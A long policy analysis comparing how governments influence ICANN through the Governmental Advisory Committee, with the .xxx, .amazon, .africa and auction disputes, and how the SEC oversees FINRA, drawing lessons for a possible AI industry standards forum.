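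The 2016 settlement also created the Empowered Community, through which five groups within ICANN can challenge the board, for example by rejecting a budget or removing directors. The GAC is one of the five, alongside the groups for internet addresses, country domains, generic domains and individual users. The Empowered Community also has a say in some changes to the bylaws. The Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) certified approval of two such changes in July 2026.

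Without a limit on their role, governments could persuade the board to follow their consensus advice and then help defeat a challenge from the people it harmed. ICANN's bylaws therefore bar the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) from deciding on a challenge to a board action based on its own consensus advice. The GAC can still argue its case in the discussions, but its support or objection does not count.

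Excluding the GAC, one of five groups, would have made some challenges harder, so the working group lowered the number of groups required. A challenge that normally needs the support of four groups needs only three if the GAC cannot take part. Without that change, all four remaining groups would have had to agree. For recalling the entire board, the lower number applies only if an independent panel has found that the board broke the bylaws by following the GAC's advice, or if no such panel is available.

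The limit is narrow because it does not apply when the board rejects GAC advice or follows advice to which a government objected. An AI forum with an appeals process would face a similar problem if the agency that recommended a standard also helped decide a company's appeal against it.

### Warnings and advice on new domains

Governments have another tool when ICANN takes applications for new generic top-level domains, which are web address endings such as .com. ICANN (2026) opened its current round of applications to public input on November 17, 2026. The round has 1,610 applications, including 333 for brands and 15 for names that applicants identify as geographic, according to CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation*.

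A single government can send an applicant an early warning that one or more governments may find the application sensitive or problematic. The rest of the GAC does not have to agree, and even observers, who have no vote in the committee, can send one. Governments and observers have 104 days after ICANN confirms the proposed names to send a warning, according to ICANN's *Community Input, Objections, and Appeals* (2025). If that period began with the November 17 announcement, it ends on March 1, 2027.

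ICANN only passes the government's warning on to the applicant. The warning must explain why the government sent it and, where possible, how the applicant could address the concern, according to ICANN's *GAC Member Early Warnings and GAC Consensus Advice* (2025). ICANN's *What options does an applicant have* lists four choices for the applicant: talk to the government, ask to change the application, proceed anyway, or withdraw for whatever refund applies.

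An early warning has no direct effect on an application, according to ICANN's *Does a GAC Member Early Warning stop an application from proceeding?* It matters because a formal objection or GAC consensus advice to the board may follow. The GAC can give consensus advice on any application, and the usual 60 percent rule then applies. The applicant guidebook for the previous round, which opened in 2012, gave consensus advice more weight by requiring the board to presume strongly that an application should fail if the advice opposed it. The group that reviewed the policy for the next round recommended dropping that presumption.

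An applicant who receives a warning therefore has to guess whether the government that issued it can persuade the rest of the committee. If the complaint is about a word that offends one country, another government may well object to making it consensus advice, so the applicant can wait. If the name belongs to a region or relates to a regulated business such as banking, many governments may share the concern and few would have a reason to object. Changing the application early is then likely to be easier than winning ten board votes later.

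## What happened when ICANN's board and governments disagreed

ICANN's longest dispute with governments was over .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography sites. It lasted from 2000 to 2011, before the 60 percent rule, so the board could still reject advice from the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) by an ordinary majority. Later disputes over .amazon and .africa raised the opposite problem, that the board followed governments too readily.

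### The refusal of .xxx

ICM Registry first applied to run .xxx in 2000, but ICANN did not select it. It applied again in March 2004, in a round for "sponsored" domains, each of which had to serve a clearly defined community. Outside evaluators accepted ICM's finances and technology but not its claim that adult entertainment was a defined community. Definitions of the content varied so much that it was hard to tell who belonged, and the evaluators thought ICM could not fix this. The board let ICM argue its case anyway, and on June 1, 2005, it voted 6 to 3, with two abstentions, to start negotiating a contract. Much of this early history comes from a review panel's declaration that ICANN (2016) later filed as an exhibit in another case.

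Governments had hardly reacted until then. That April the GAC's chair had told ICANN's chief executive that no member had raised specific reservations in the committee about any application in the round. The Netherlands, Brazil and others complained only in July. The US representative replied that the committee had had several chances to speak up, and admitted that its working group lacked the resources to follow the subject. A Swedish state secretary later wrote that governments had probably all assumed ICANN's negative view of 2000 would stand. Officials had the right to advise throughout, but it helped them little because they were not following the application.

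Two letters then stalled the contract. On August 11, 2005, five days before the board was due to consider it, Michael Gallagher of the US Commerce Department asked for more time, citing nearly 6,000 letters and emails against .xxx. The GAC's chair made a similar request the next day, in a personal capacity. In September the board voted 11 to 0, with three abstentions, to send its staff back to negotiate more conditions, according to ICANN's *Proposed sTLD Agreement with ICM Registry* (2007).

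The GAC had not yet given any formal advice on .xxx. But Gallagher's department still controlled the root, the central list of top-level domains, and there were signs inside the department that it might keep .xxx out even if ICANN approved it. The panel attributed the department's change of position to a campaign by American religious groups, since officials there had earlier seemed to favor the application. So in the clearest case of a government changing the board's course, the government acted outside the advisory committee, and it was the only one that could have blocked the domain by itself.

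The committee gave its formal views in March 2006, in a communiqué from Wellington. Several members were "emphatically opposed" to the domain. The committee as a whole wanted enforceable contract terms on illegal and offensive content, protection of vulnerable people, tracing website owners, and trademarks and sensitive names. In May the board voted down a revised contract by 9 to 5. A year later, in Lisbon, the committee said it was also worried that the contract could draw ICANN into overseeing what people publish online.

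On March 30, 2007, ICANN's board rejected the contract and the application. The vote was 9 to 5, with the chief executive abstaining, according to Fox News' *Internet Addressing Agency Nixes XXX Porn Domain*. Three of the board's five stated grounds drew on the governments' communiqués. But the first ground was that ICM had failed the community test, a conclusion the evaluators had reached in 2004 without government advice. The resolution therefore leaves it unclear whether the governments' advice alone would have been enough to defeat the application.

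### The review panel and the reversal

ICM challenged the refusal through independent review, a previously unused procedure in which outside arbitrators declare whether the board has followed ICANN's articles and bylaws. ICM argued, among other things, that ICANN had exceeded its technical mission by considering public policy at all. ICANN replied that its bylaws required it to consider the GAC's opinion.

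After a five-day hearing, the three arbitrators split 2 to 1 in their declaration of February 19, 2010. The majority found that the board had already decided in June 2005 that ICM met the community test, and that reopening the point was inconsistent with applying "neutral, objective and fair documented policy". The dissenter thought ICM had never met the test and that the board had refused it openly and on the merits. All three agreed that their findings did not bind ICANN. ICANN still had to cover the proceeding's costs of about $478,000, excluding each side's lawyers, according to an extract in ICANN's *Independent Review Panel decision regarding .xxx*.

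In June 2010 the board accepted the majority's main findings, which left it with two conflicting sets of non-binding advice. The arbitrators had found that the community test was settled in ICM's favor. The governments still did not accept that, and some opposed the domain altogether.

The board announced in December 2010 that it intended to sign the contract and opened formal talks with the GAC. The talks moved from Brussels to San Francisco and ended there without agreement on March 17, 2011. The board approved the contract the next day. It recorded in ICANN's *Adopted Board Resolutions* (2011) that it had consulted in good faith and had found no mutually acceptable solution.

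ICANN's board answered the governments in writing in *Rationale for Approving Registry Agreement with ICM's for .XXX sTLD* (2011). The GAC had warned that some countries might block .xxx and that experts saw this as a risk to the stability of the domain name system. The board replied that countries already blocked domains and that nothing suggested .xxx would be different. On the community test, it said it could not reopen a decision the panel had treated as final.

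The board reversed its position on content. In 2007 it agreed with the governments that the contract could force ICANN to police what websites published. In 2011 it decided that checking whether ICM followed its own policies did not amount to policing content. The governments' concern had barely changed in those four years, but ICM had rewritten its contract and the panel had removed the board's main independent reason for saying no. This suggests that the advice carried more weight in 2007 because it supported a conclusion the directors could also reach without it.

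The rewritten contract gave governments a good part of what they had requested in 2006. ICM's policies let governments reserve names of cultural or religious significance, and its policy council had to include a child protection advocate. The company would also verify its customers' identities and could quickly take down clear cases of abuse. According to the board, the GAC did not dispute in March 2011 that the contract covered all four subjects. Although the board formally rejected government advice on .xxx, governments had helped shape the terms on which the domain opened. ICANN's staff had been negotiating with their requests in mind since 2006, though other critics of the domain had raised many of the same concerns and also deserve some of the credit.

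### How directors explained their votes

ICANN's *Transcript of Director Voting Statements for Resolutions 2011.03.18.23* (2011) records several directors' explanations of their votes. Board members rarely explain in such detail how they weigh government advice.

Of the three who voted no, only Katim Touray gave relations with governments as his reason. He believed that many governments would be happy to see ICANN gone and its work moved to international bodies, and he called the relationship potentially "existential". His reasoning resembles DeMarzo and colleagues' model, in which a private body makes concessions to avoid losing its role to the state. George Sadowsky gave other reasons, including doubts about ICM's support and a fear that filtering of .xxx would eventually fragment the domain name system. Kuo-Wei Wu agreed with him.

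Rita Rodin Johnston voted against .xxx in 2007 but later voted for it. She said that approving the domain would look like ignoring governments, but she decided it would be worse to dishonor a review process that ICANN had set up to check its own decisions. Bertrand de La Chapelle shared many of the opponents' concerns but also voted in favor, partly because he expected that a refusal would only lead to another application for .xxx later, with fewer restrictions.

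The chief executive, Rod Beckstrom, abstained. He was worried by the panel majority's view of how much business judgment the board could use, and he described the GAC's concerns as "directional" though not "a clear decision". That vagueness probably hurt the governments, because the GAC had given the board a list of concerns and a report that its members disagreed, while the arbitrators had given it specific findings after a hearing with evidence from both sides.

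### Whether nine votes would be enough today

The board approved .xxx by nine votes to three, with four abstentions. Nine of 16 is 56.25 percent, one vote short of the present 60 percent rule, though the result depends on how abstentions are counted. eWeek's *ICANN Approves .XXX Domain for Adult Web Content* (2011) reported that two of the four abstaining directors cited possible conflicts of interest.

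| Who counts toward the total | In favor | Reaches 60 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 directors | 56% | No |
| 14, without the two with possible conflicts | 64% | Yes |
| 12, without any who abstained | 75% | Yes |

At the meeting, one director, Sébastien Bachollet, complained that an abstention in effect counted against a motion, and the board's chair, Peter Dengate Thrush, confirmed that it did under the bylaws. According to ICANN's transcript, Bachollet said he would have supported .xxx if he had been able to vote, which would have been the tenth vote in favor. The present clause also counts the directors present, so one who attends and abstains still makes the 60 percent threshold harder to reach.

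An AI forum would face this problem often, because its board members would regularly vote on matters that affect their own companies. Suppose one of six member companies has to stand aside from a vote on rejecting government advice. The other five need four votes to reach 60 percent if the forum still counts that company in the total, but only three if it doesn't.

The main objection to .xxx probably would not have triggered the special vote either, because the 60 percent rule covers only advice that the GAC adopts with no formal objection. In its letter of March 16, 2011, the GAC reported that some members were emphatically opposed to .xxx while others neither endorsed nor opposed it. The board concluded that this was not advice to approve or refuse the domain. ICANN's rationale is slightly inconsistent, since elsewhere it describes the 2006 communiqué as noting the GAC's opposition, but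 a statement that members disagree is hard to read as a common position.

Other parts of the advice might have qualified. In August 2010 the GAC's chair wrote that the committee recommended a new procedure for objecting to culturally or religiously sensitive names, and that it should apply to all pending applications, including ICM's. The board refused to apply it to .xxx because ICM was entitled to the 2004 rules. If no government had formally objected to that recommendation, the board might have needed ten votes to approve .xxx under today's rules, even though the governments disagreed about pornography itself.

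The approval also made governments harder to satisfy. In April 2011 ICANN published draft rules for the next round, including the strong presumption against applications that the GAC opposed by consensus. Michael Palage, who proposed a 66 percent threshold that month in CircleID, thought the presumption would have satisfied governments six to twelve months earlier but probably no longer would after the .xxx decision. The US Commerce Department had proposed letting any government object to a new domain for any reason, and requiring ICANN to refuse the application if the rest of the committee did not oppose the objection. But other governments' representatives turned this down and asked for an advisory role, according to the Benton Institute's *ICANN*.

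### .amazon and .africa

In the round that opened in 2012, the retailer Amazon applied for .amazon, a name it shares with the river and its surrounding region. The GAC advised that the applications should not proceed, and the board accepted the advice in 2014.

Amazon also went to independent review. In 2017 a panel recommended that the board promptly reconsider the applications and judge for itself whether there were well-founded public policy reasons to refuse them. According to BTW Media, the panel objected that the record did not show the board weighing the governments' concerns independently. The panel did not dismiss those concerns or rule that Amazon should have the name. That October the board asked the GAC for more information about the merits of its advice.

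The board then spent more than a year looking for terms that both Amazon and the Amazon basin countries could accept. In May 2019 it decided that the company's proposed commitments were good enough and told staff to continue processing the applications, although governments were still unhappy. The advice delayed Amazon for about five years after the board accepted it but did not decide the outcome.

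In April 2013 ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee advised by consensus against DCA Trust's application to run .africa, and a committee of the board accepted the advice that June. DCA Trust sought independent review, and in July 2015 the panel in *DCA Trust v. ICANN* declared that the board had breached ICANN's rules. The panel said it would have expected the board to at least investigate further before rejecting the application based on the advice. ICANN resumed its evaluation of DCA Trust's application, but the application did not succeed, and in 2017 .africa went to a rival applicant that the African Union supported.

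Together with .xxx, these cases set two limits on the board. It may not ignore government advice, and has to respond with reasons and try to reach agreement. It also may not follow the advice merely because governments gave it. A board that wants to follow the GAC has to find out why governments hold their view, decide whether their reasons are good, and keep a record showing that it did both.

Companies on an AI forum's board could adopt a standard that burdens a smaller rival and then say that the government recommended it. The second duty, to exercise independent judgment, would make them defend the standard on its merits. It would also give officials a reason to explain their advice properly. But the duty had force at ICANN because a disappointed applicant could have the board's decision reviewed. A startup shut out by an AI forum's standard would need a similar right, and so would people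 put at risk by a lax standard.

Independent judgment is harder, however, when the evidence is secret. ICANN's board can assess why governments object to a company owning the name of a river, because the reasons are historical and political, not secret. If an intelligence agency told an AI forum that a certain capability was dangerous but could not say how it knew, the forum's board could not meet the standard of the .amazon panel without seeing evidence it is not allowed to see. The forum would have to decide in advance whether someone with a security clearance could examine such evidence on the board's behalf.

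### Auctions for contested names

The most recent of the four disputes was about a general rule and ended in a compromise. When several applicants want the same domain and cannot agree among themselves, ICANN can hold an auction as a last resort. A community group bidding against a large company would presumably lose most of these auctions. In June 2023 the GAC advised the board to take steps to avoid auctions between commercial and noncommercial applicants, and suggested looking at alternatives such as drawing lots.

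The board delayed its answer while it considered related policy recommendations. On June 8, 2024, it gave formal notice that it might act inconsistently with the GAC's advice. Its reasons were that ICANN would have trouble using business plans to sort applicants into commercial and noncommercial, that drawing lots might be illegal, and that policy ICANN's participants had already developed kept the auctions. The GAC then asked for an urgent discussion across all of ICANN.

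That discussion produced a different remedy. Applicants can name a replacement domain to reduce their chance of ending up in a contest, and auctions remain available for unresolved contests. On January 26, 2025, the board rejected the GAC's original advice and adopted the substitute, which the GAC had accepted. In BTW Media's reading, the advice changed the board's options but did not control its final choice.

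This is probably the best case for an advisory role in which the board must respond to advice. The governments had spotted a real problem but proposed a weak solution. Because the board had to say exactly what was wrong with the solution, other people could look for a better one. An ordinary refusal letter might have ended the matter in 2023. However, the outcome came 19 months after the advice. ICANN could wait because the new round had not opened, but an AI forum that took as long over a testing standard might finish after several generations of models had been released and replaced. It is also too early to say whether replacement names help poorer applicants, since the current round will be the first real test.

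### Why a count of rejections says little about influence

ICANN keeps a public register of GAC advice that lists each item's date and topic and the board's response. The four disputes show why counting the board's rejections would be a misleading way to measure the committee's influence.

| Dispute | Formal response to the advice | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| .xxx | Rejected, 2011 | Domain approved, with contract terms that governments had requested |
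| .amazon | Accepted, 2014 | Board let the applications proceed in 2019 despite governments' concerns |
| .africa | Accepted, 2013 | Panel reopened the application, but a rival won the domain |
| Auctions | Rejected as presented, 2025 | Auctions stayed, and applicants could name a replacement |

By a simple count, governments had two successes and two failures, but they arguably got more from the auction advice the board rejected than from the .amazon advice it accepted. BTW Media points out that an "accepted" item may still depend on later policy work, and that the board may mark an item "closed" because it has replied, even if nothing changed.

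Even if every entry in the register of advice were labeled correctly, the register would leave out what happens before a vote. Staff may drop a proposal because they expect governments to object, or directors may soften it because they doubt they could find ten votes to reject the advice. The register would also have left out the most effective intervention of the early years, the 2005 US letter that delayed the .xxx contract, because the GAC had issued no advice on the domain.

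A high acceptance rate can also mean that the advice made no difference. If a committee recommends 20 measures that the board had already planned, its acceptance rate is 100 percent but it has no influence. Another committee might have only five of its 20 recommendations accepted and still have far more influence, because the board was initially inclined against those five. Measuring influence therefore requires knowing what the board would have done without the advice.

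Comparing drafts can help show whether government advice influenced a board. If the board's proposal moved toward the advice after receiving it, influence is at least plausible. ICANN published successive versions of its .xxx contracts, which allows some of this comparison. An AI forum that wanted outsiders to judge its government adviser's role could keep each draft standard with the official's comments and release them once the security risk had passed. It would have to start early, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a board's original intentions years later.

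At the same March 2011 meeting where it approved .xxx, ICANN's board considered 27 recommendations from the organization's first accountability review and asked the GAC to help carry out the ones that concerned the committee. The board also asked staff for ways to measure progress, because it thought later assessments would suffer without them. But it is much easier to measure whether ICANN carried out a recommendation than whether governments changed a decision.

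### How far these cases carry

Four prominent disputes are a biased sample of how governments and ICANN's board work together, because people remember and document the cases that go wrong. Most advice may be routine and most responses quick, in which case these disputes make the system look slower and more bitter than it is. They may also make it look fairer than it is, because .xxx, .amazon and .africa all involved an applicant with enough money and persistence to take ICANN to review. Applicants who gave up after a government's first complaint never got a panel declaration.

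These cases show that a board can reject governments' advice and survive, as ICANN's did in 2011, and that it can follow their advice and be found in breach of its own rules. They are much weaker evidence of how often either would happen in another body.

ICANN also has a power that an AI forum lacks, because it decides which top-level domains enter the global domain name system and applicants cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. That is why ICM pursued .xxx for more than a decade and Amazon kept negotiating for years. When the board accepted government advice, the advice affected the applicant immediately because no domain could open without ICANN's consent. An AI developer can release a model without a trade body's consent and can leave a forum whose standards it dislikes. Even if government advice persuaded every director of such a forum, it might not restrain a company that left.

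## FINRA, where the government approves the rules

FINRA membership is practically indispensable for most US securities brokers, as Frazier (2026) points out in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*. They cannot leave FINRA the way an AI developer could leave a trade body. The government has authority over FINRA rather than an advisory role. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, can rewrite them and can cancel its punishments, yet no serving SEC official sits on its board. At ICANN, by contrast, governments have a liaison at board meetings but no power to decide.

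### Who runs FINRA and who pays

FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 brokers, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Its board has 22 seats, with 10 for the industry, 11 for the public and one for the chief executive. Member firms elect only seven of the industry governors, and the board appoints the rest from candidates its nominating committee proposes. So FINRA is less industry-led than the Frontier Model Forum, where representatives of the member companies make up the whole board.

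A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a broker, but past ties are allowed. FINRA's current list of public governors includes a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, and two former directors of the SEC's Division of Trading and Markets, which handles FINRA's rule filings. The chair, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of the brokerage group Raymond James Financial, as FINRA noted when member firms reelected him.

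The firms also provide most of FINRA's money. Its operating revenue in 2025 was $1.66 billion, and 60 percent came from regulatory fees, which depend mainly on firms' income, trading volume and staff numbers. FINRA must file every fee change with the SEC. When fees came in above forecast, the board approved $150 million in rebates to members. FINRA's budget assumes no income from fines, so it does not need them to balance its books, according to its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026).

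FINRA expects to spend about $1.2 billion on operations in 2026, more than 120 times the annual budget of CAISI, the US center that tests AI models. An industry can pay for far more expertise than a small agency can, which is a large part of the case for self-regulation.

### One rule, from draft to force

FINRA runs a free public database, BrokerCheck, that includes customers' complaints against brokers. A broker can ask arbitrators to have a complaint deleted, or "expunged", if it is false, clearly mistaken or about something the broker had no part in. A court must then order or confirm the deletion. Many brokers made these requests by bringing a case against their own firm. The customer was not a party to the case, and the firm often had little reason to object. The Public Investors Advocate Bar Association, a group of lawyers who represent investors, counted 2,506 such cases from January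 2019 to August 2023, and brokers succeeded in 2,259 of them (The DI Wire, 2023).

FINRA had proposed tighter expungement rules in December 2017, according to the law firm Bressler's *FINRA Withdraws Proposed Expungement Rule Changes from SEC Consideration*. It later sent the SEC a version that would have created a special roster of trained arbitrators. The SEC had until May 28, 2021, to decide. A week before the deadline, the investors' lawyers argued that the plan would not solve the problem. FINRA withdrew the plan on May 28 "following consultations with the SEC staff", according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Withdraws Rule Creating Expungement Arbitrator Roster* (2021).

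Formally, FINRA had only consulted the SEC's staff, as it might consult an adviser, but it knew that the SEC could disapprove the rule. FINRA may also have been responding to the lawyers' criticism, so the episode does not prove that the SEC's power forced the withdrawal. A count of formal disapprovals would leave out such a case, and ICANN's register has the same weakness.

FINRA filed a second version in 2022. The Federal Register (2023) gives the main dates up to approval:

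| Date | Step | Days after publication |
|---|---|---|
| July 29, 2022 | FINRA files the rule | |
| August 15, 2022 | SEC publishes it for comment | 0 |
| November 10, 2022 | FINRA answers comments and amends the rule; SEC opens formal proceedings | 87 |
| April 3, 2023 | FINRA answers more comments and amends it again | 231 |
| April 12, 2023 | SEC approves it | 240 |
| October 16, 2023 | Rule takes effect | 427 |

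Section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act (*Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*) sets the timetable. After a proposed rule is published, the SEC has 45 days to approve it, disapprove it or open formal proceedings, and can take up to 45 more. Formal proceedings must end within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. The SEC approved the expungement rule on the last possible day, and the rule took effect almost six years after it was first proposed.

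If the SEC misses its deadline, the law treats the rule as approved. This stops the agency from blocking a proposal by ignoring it, but it also means an overworked agency approves rules by default. Section 19 goes further than Aghion and Tirole's model of an overloaded boss, because a rule can pass even if nobody at the agency reads it.

The SEC must approve a FINRA rule that it finds consistent with the securities laws, even if its own officials would have written a different one. But it can also add to, delete from or cancel FINRA's rules on its own initiative, after publishing its reasons and hearing objections in writing and in person. The law then treats the new text as FINRA's rule and not the SEC's, so a private body can end up enforcing a rule that its board opposed.

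Under the expungement rule, FINRA now picks three arbitrators at random from a specially trained roster to decide a stand-alone request, and all three must agree before a complaint can be expunged. Brokers can no longer help choose the arbitrators, and they face strict time limits, as FINRA's *Expungement of Customer Dispute Information* explains.

### Officials who can only comment

Some officials have a purely advisory role even in this system. If a FINRA rule mainly concerns trading in government securities, the SEC must normally consult the Treasury first, and it must answer any written comments from the Treasury before it approves the rule. If the Treasury concludes that the rule would make the market less liquid or burden competition unnecessarily, the SEC can still approve it, but only after finding that the rule is necessary anyway. ICANN's board has a similar duty to respond to governments,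 but the Treasury's advice goes to another public agency.

State securities regulators have a weaker position, and a recent dispute gives some idea of how much influence they have. For almost 25 years, FINRA's rules required customers who frequently bought and sold the same securities within a day to keep at least $25,000 in their accounts. FINRA reviewed the requirement in 2024 after customers and brokers complained, and in December 2025 it proposed a replacement. Under the new rule, customers need enough money in their accounts to cover the risk they take on during the day, however often they trade.

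The state regulators' association objected that commission-free trading and social media promoters were encouraging inexperienced investors to take risks, and that FINRA had not gathered enough evidence for such a large change. FINRA replied that technology had changed, that firms already monitored these risks in real time, and that customers would still have to put up money against their trades. Most other commenters supported the change, including many individual investors and the brokerages Robinhood and Charles Schwab. The SEC approved it on April 14, 2026, 90 days after publication. The SEC's order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026), describes the objection at length, but FINRA amended only the timetable and minor wording. The rule took effect on June 4, and firms that need longer have until October 20, 2027, according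 to FINRA (2026).

The state regulators got a written reply and no visible change to the substance of the rule. They may have had the weaker argument, and one dispute can't show how often they lose. They gained more from the expungement rule, which requires FINRA to notify them of expungement requests and lets them take part in hearings on stand-alone requests. In both cases, though, the SEC made the final decision.

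### One punishment, from FINRA to the courts

The case of John Saad, a broker in Atlanta, went through almost every stage of review that FINRA's system allows. In 2006 Saad claimed about $1,500 in false expenses from his employer, mostly for a business trip he had not taken. The employer fired him. FINRA brought a complaint in 2007, and a hearing panel barred him from the industry the next year.

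Saad appealed to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which includes both industry members and outsiders. For terms starting in 2026, the board appointed a law professor, a retiree and an executive at a trading firm to the council, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2025). The council upheld the bar in 2009, and the SEC did so in 2010. In 2013 a federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back because the SEC had not considered points in Saad's favor, including that his employer had fired him before FINRA acted. FINRA and the SEC reconsidered and reached the same result in 2015. The court sent the case back again in 2017 so that the SEC could consider a new Supreme Court decision on penalties. The SEC upheld the bar again in 2019, and the court agreed in 2020, 13 years after the complaint.

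Most cases presumably end much sooner, but Saad's shows how long appeals over a binding punishment can last. An appeal to the SEC does not suspend the punishment unless the SEC orders it, so a broker can be out of work while the appeal is pending. The same appeals court has since found that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC has reviewed the case. That ruling is part of the constitutional dispute over private regulators.

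The SEC's review protects brokers better than it protects their customers. In an appeal, the SEC can cancel or reduce a punishment it finds excessive, but it cannot increase one it finds too light. If FINRA is too lenient, the SEC has to bring its own case against the broker or act against FINRA. The SEC can censure FINRA, limit its activities, suspend or revoke its registration, or remove its officers if they fail, without a reasonable excuse, to enforce the rules. The SEC would find it hard to use the harshest of these measures because it depends on FINRA to supervise 3,200 firms.

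### How federal power grew

The government had less control at first. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, compared the government's power to a loaded shotgun that it would keep "behind the door" and hope never to use. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. It led to the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which later became FINRA.

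Self-regulation performed worse than Congress had hoped, and in 1975 Congress greatly expanded the SEC's authority. More of the private bodies' rules and punishments became subject to federal approval or review, and the SEC gained more power to change their rules. According to Frazier, the SEC also used informal pressure to influence them.

These powers did not prevent the NASD's worst scandal. The NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and was responsible for policing the dealers who traded on it. Prices at the time moved in eighths of a dollar. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz compared 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks with 100 similar stocks on other exchanges, using quotes from 1991. For 70 of the Nasdaq stocks, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths.

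Dealers earn the gap between their buying and selling prices. If they all avoid odd eighths, the smallest gap is 25 cents a share instead of 12.5 cents. At that gap, a customer who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would lose $250 to the dealers instead of $125. Christie and Schultz could not explain the pattern by ordinary trading costs and raised the possibility that the dealers were tacitly colluding. Newspapers reported the finding in May 1994. In a second paper, with Jeffrey Harris, Christie and Schultz found that dealers in several leading stocks, including Microsoft, began using odd eighths almost immediately afterwards, and that the gap in those stocks fell by nearly half.

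In August 1996, after an investigation, the SEC published a report criticizing the NASD for failing to police the market and for letting dealers have too much influence over it. The SEC also censured the NASD, which agreed to fill at least half of the seats on its governing boards with people from outside the industry, make its regulatory staff more independent, and spend an extra $100 million on enforcement and market surveillance over five years. The NASD had already begun to move regulation into a separate subsidiary, on the advice of a committee it had appointed after the scandal broke. It later sold Nasdaq, and in 2007 it combined with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms to form FINRA, whose financial reserves originally came from the Nasdaq sale.

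The SEC had held its stronger powers for 19 years when two academics working from price data made the problem public. Such powers are of little use to an agency that does not know there is a problem. Once the evidence was public, the SEC could make the NASD reorganize itself. An adviser with the same evidence could have embarrassed the NASD, and the speed with which dealers changed their quotes suggests that embarrassment can achieve a lot. But an adviser could not have required new boards or a larger enforcement budget.

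### What the numbers can and can't attribute to self-regulation

The best-known study of misconduct among US brokers is *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru. They used BrokerCheck records for all of the roughly 1.2 million people registered at any point between 2005 and 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, which included customer complaints that ended in a settlement or award as well as regulatory and criminal findings. People with such a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Around half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found another in the industry within a year.

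The study's findings look bad for FINRA, which decides who can stay in the industry. In 2025 it barred 187 people, or about 0.03 percent of those registered. But the study has no comparison group of similar brokers under a purely governmental regulator, so it cannot show whether such a regulator would have done better. The study was also possible only because the self-regulatory system collects and publishes complaints.

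*Deleting Misconduct* (2021), by Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob, comes closer to testing one of FINRA's own procedures. They collected 6,660 requests to delete complaints and found that about 70 percent of those decided on the merits succeeded. Brokers who had won a deletion were 3.3 times as likely to engage in new misconduct as the average broker. If arbitrators had removed only false complaints, these brokers would probably have behaved about as well as others. Some may have worked in lines of business that attract more complaints, true or false, but a gap that large suggests the old procedure removed a good deal of information customers could have used. FINRA wrote the procedure and the SEC approved it, so the blame is harder to assign.

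The 2023 rule offers a before-and-after comparison. From October 16, 2023, to December 1, 2024, brokers filed 143 stand-alone requests, compared with 681 in the same period a year earlier, according to Rozen, in *Expungement Requests at Finra Drop Nearly 80% Following Reforms*. Rozen warns that the earlier figures were inflated, and some brokers had an obvious reason to file before the rules tightened. Filings then recovered, to 313 in 2025. The results of stand-alone requests under the new rule, from FINRA's own statistics, are:

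| Decided in | Complaints considered | Deleted | Share deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 62 | 38 | 61% |
| 2025 | 254 | 174 | 69% |
| January and February 2026 | 61 | 46 | 75% |

The overall share is 68 percent, well below the 90 percent that the investors' lawyers counted under the old rules. The figures are not quite comparable, because the lawyers counted cases, and one case can involve several complaints. The new rule probably made deletion harder. But the share has risen each year, perhaps because brokers and their lawyers have learned which requests are likely to succeed, so the first-year results made the reform look more effective than it has been since.

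A 2010 law requires the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the SEC's supervision of FINRA every three years. Its first review, in 2012, found that the SEC had concentrated on the programs it considered riskiest and had given little or no attention to others, such as FINRA's governance and executive pay. It also recommended that the SEC encourage FINRA to check whether old rules still worked, the kind of review that later led to the end of the $25,000 requirement. In December 2021 the GAO was still asking for better ways to measure whether the SEC's oversight met its goals. The GAO's reviews are useful evidence of the SEC's effort, but they do not estimate how much fraud the arrangement prevents, and nobody seems to have a good estimate.

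### Too close to brokers, or an arm of the state

One criticism of FINRA is that it is too close to the brokers it regulates. Edwards (2023), a law professor whose comment letters preceded some of the expungement changes, argues that most expungement requests still get no real scrutiny and that an administrative procedure would work much better than arbitration. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework*, Steele (2026) concludes from financial history that self-regulatory bodies can be only one part of a regulatory system.

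FINRA defended expungement as rare. Welsch reports in *Finra Withdraws Expungement Proposal Amid Sharp Criticism* that of the 35,000 complaints that entered brokers' records from 2015 to 2020, only about 1,550, or 4 percent, had been deleted by May 2021. This is compatible with the critics' 90 percent figure because most brokers never ask for a deletion. But it is a weak defense, since it doesn't show that the complaints arbitrators deleted were false. The 2023 rule is a better reply because it took away brokers' say over who would judge their requests.

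FINRA brought 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22 percent from 552 in 2024, according to a count by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). The decline could reflect better behavior, a more lenient regulator or a change in the kinds of cases FINRA pursues. InvestmentNews connects it to the Trump administration's lighter approach to regulation, but also notes that enforcement has been falling for a decade. If FINRA does become more lenient when Washington does, that supports the second complaint, not the first.

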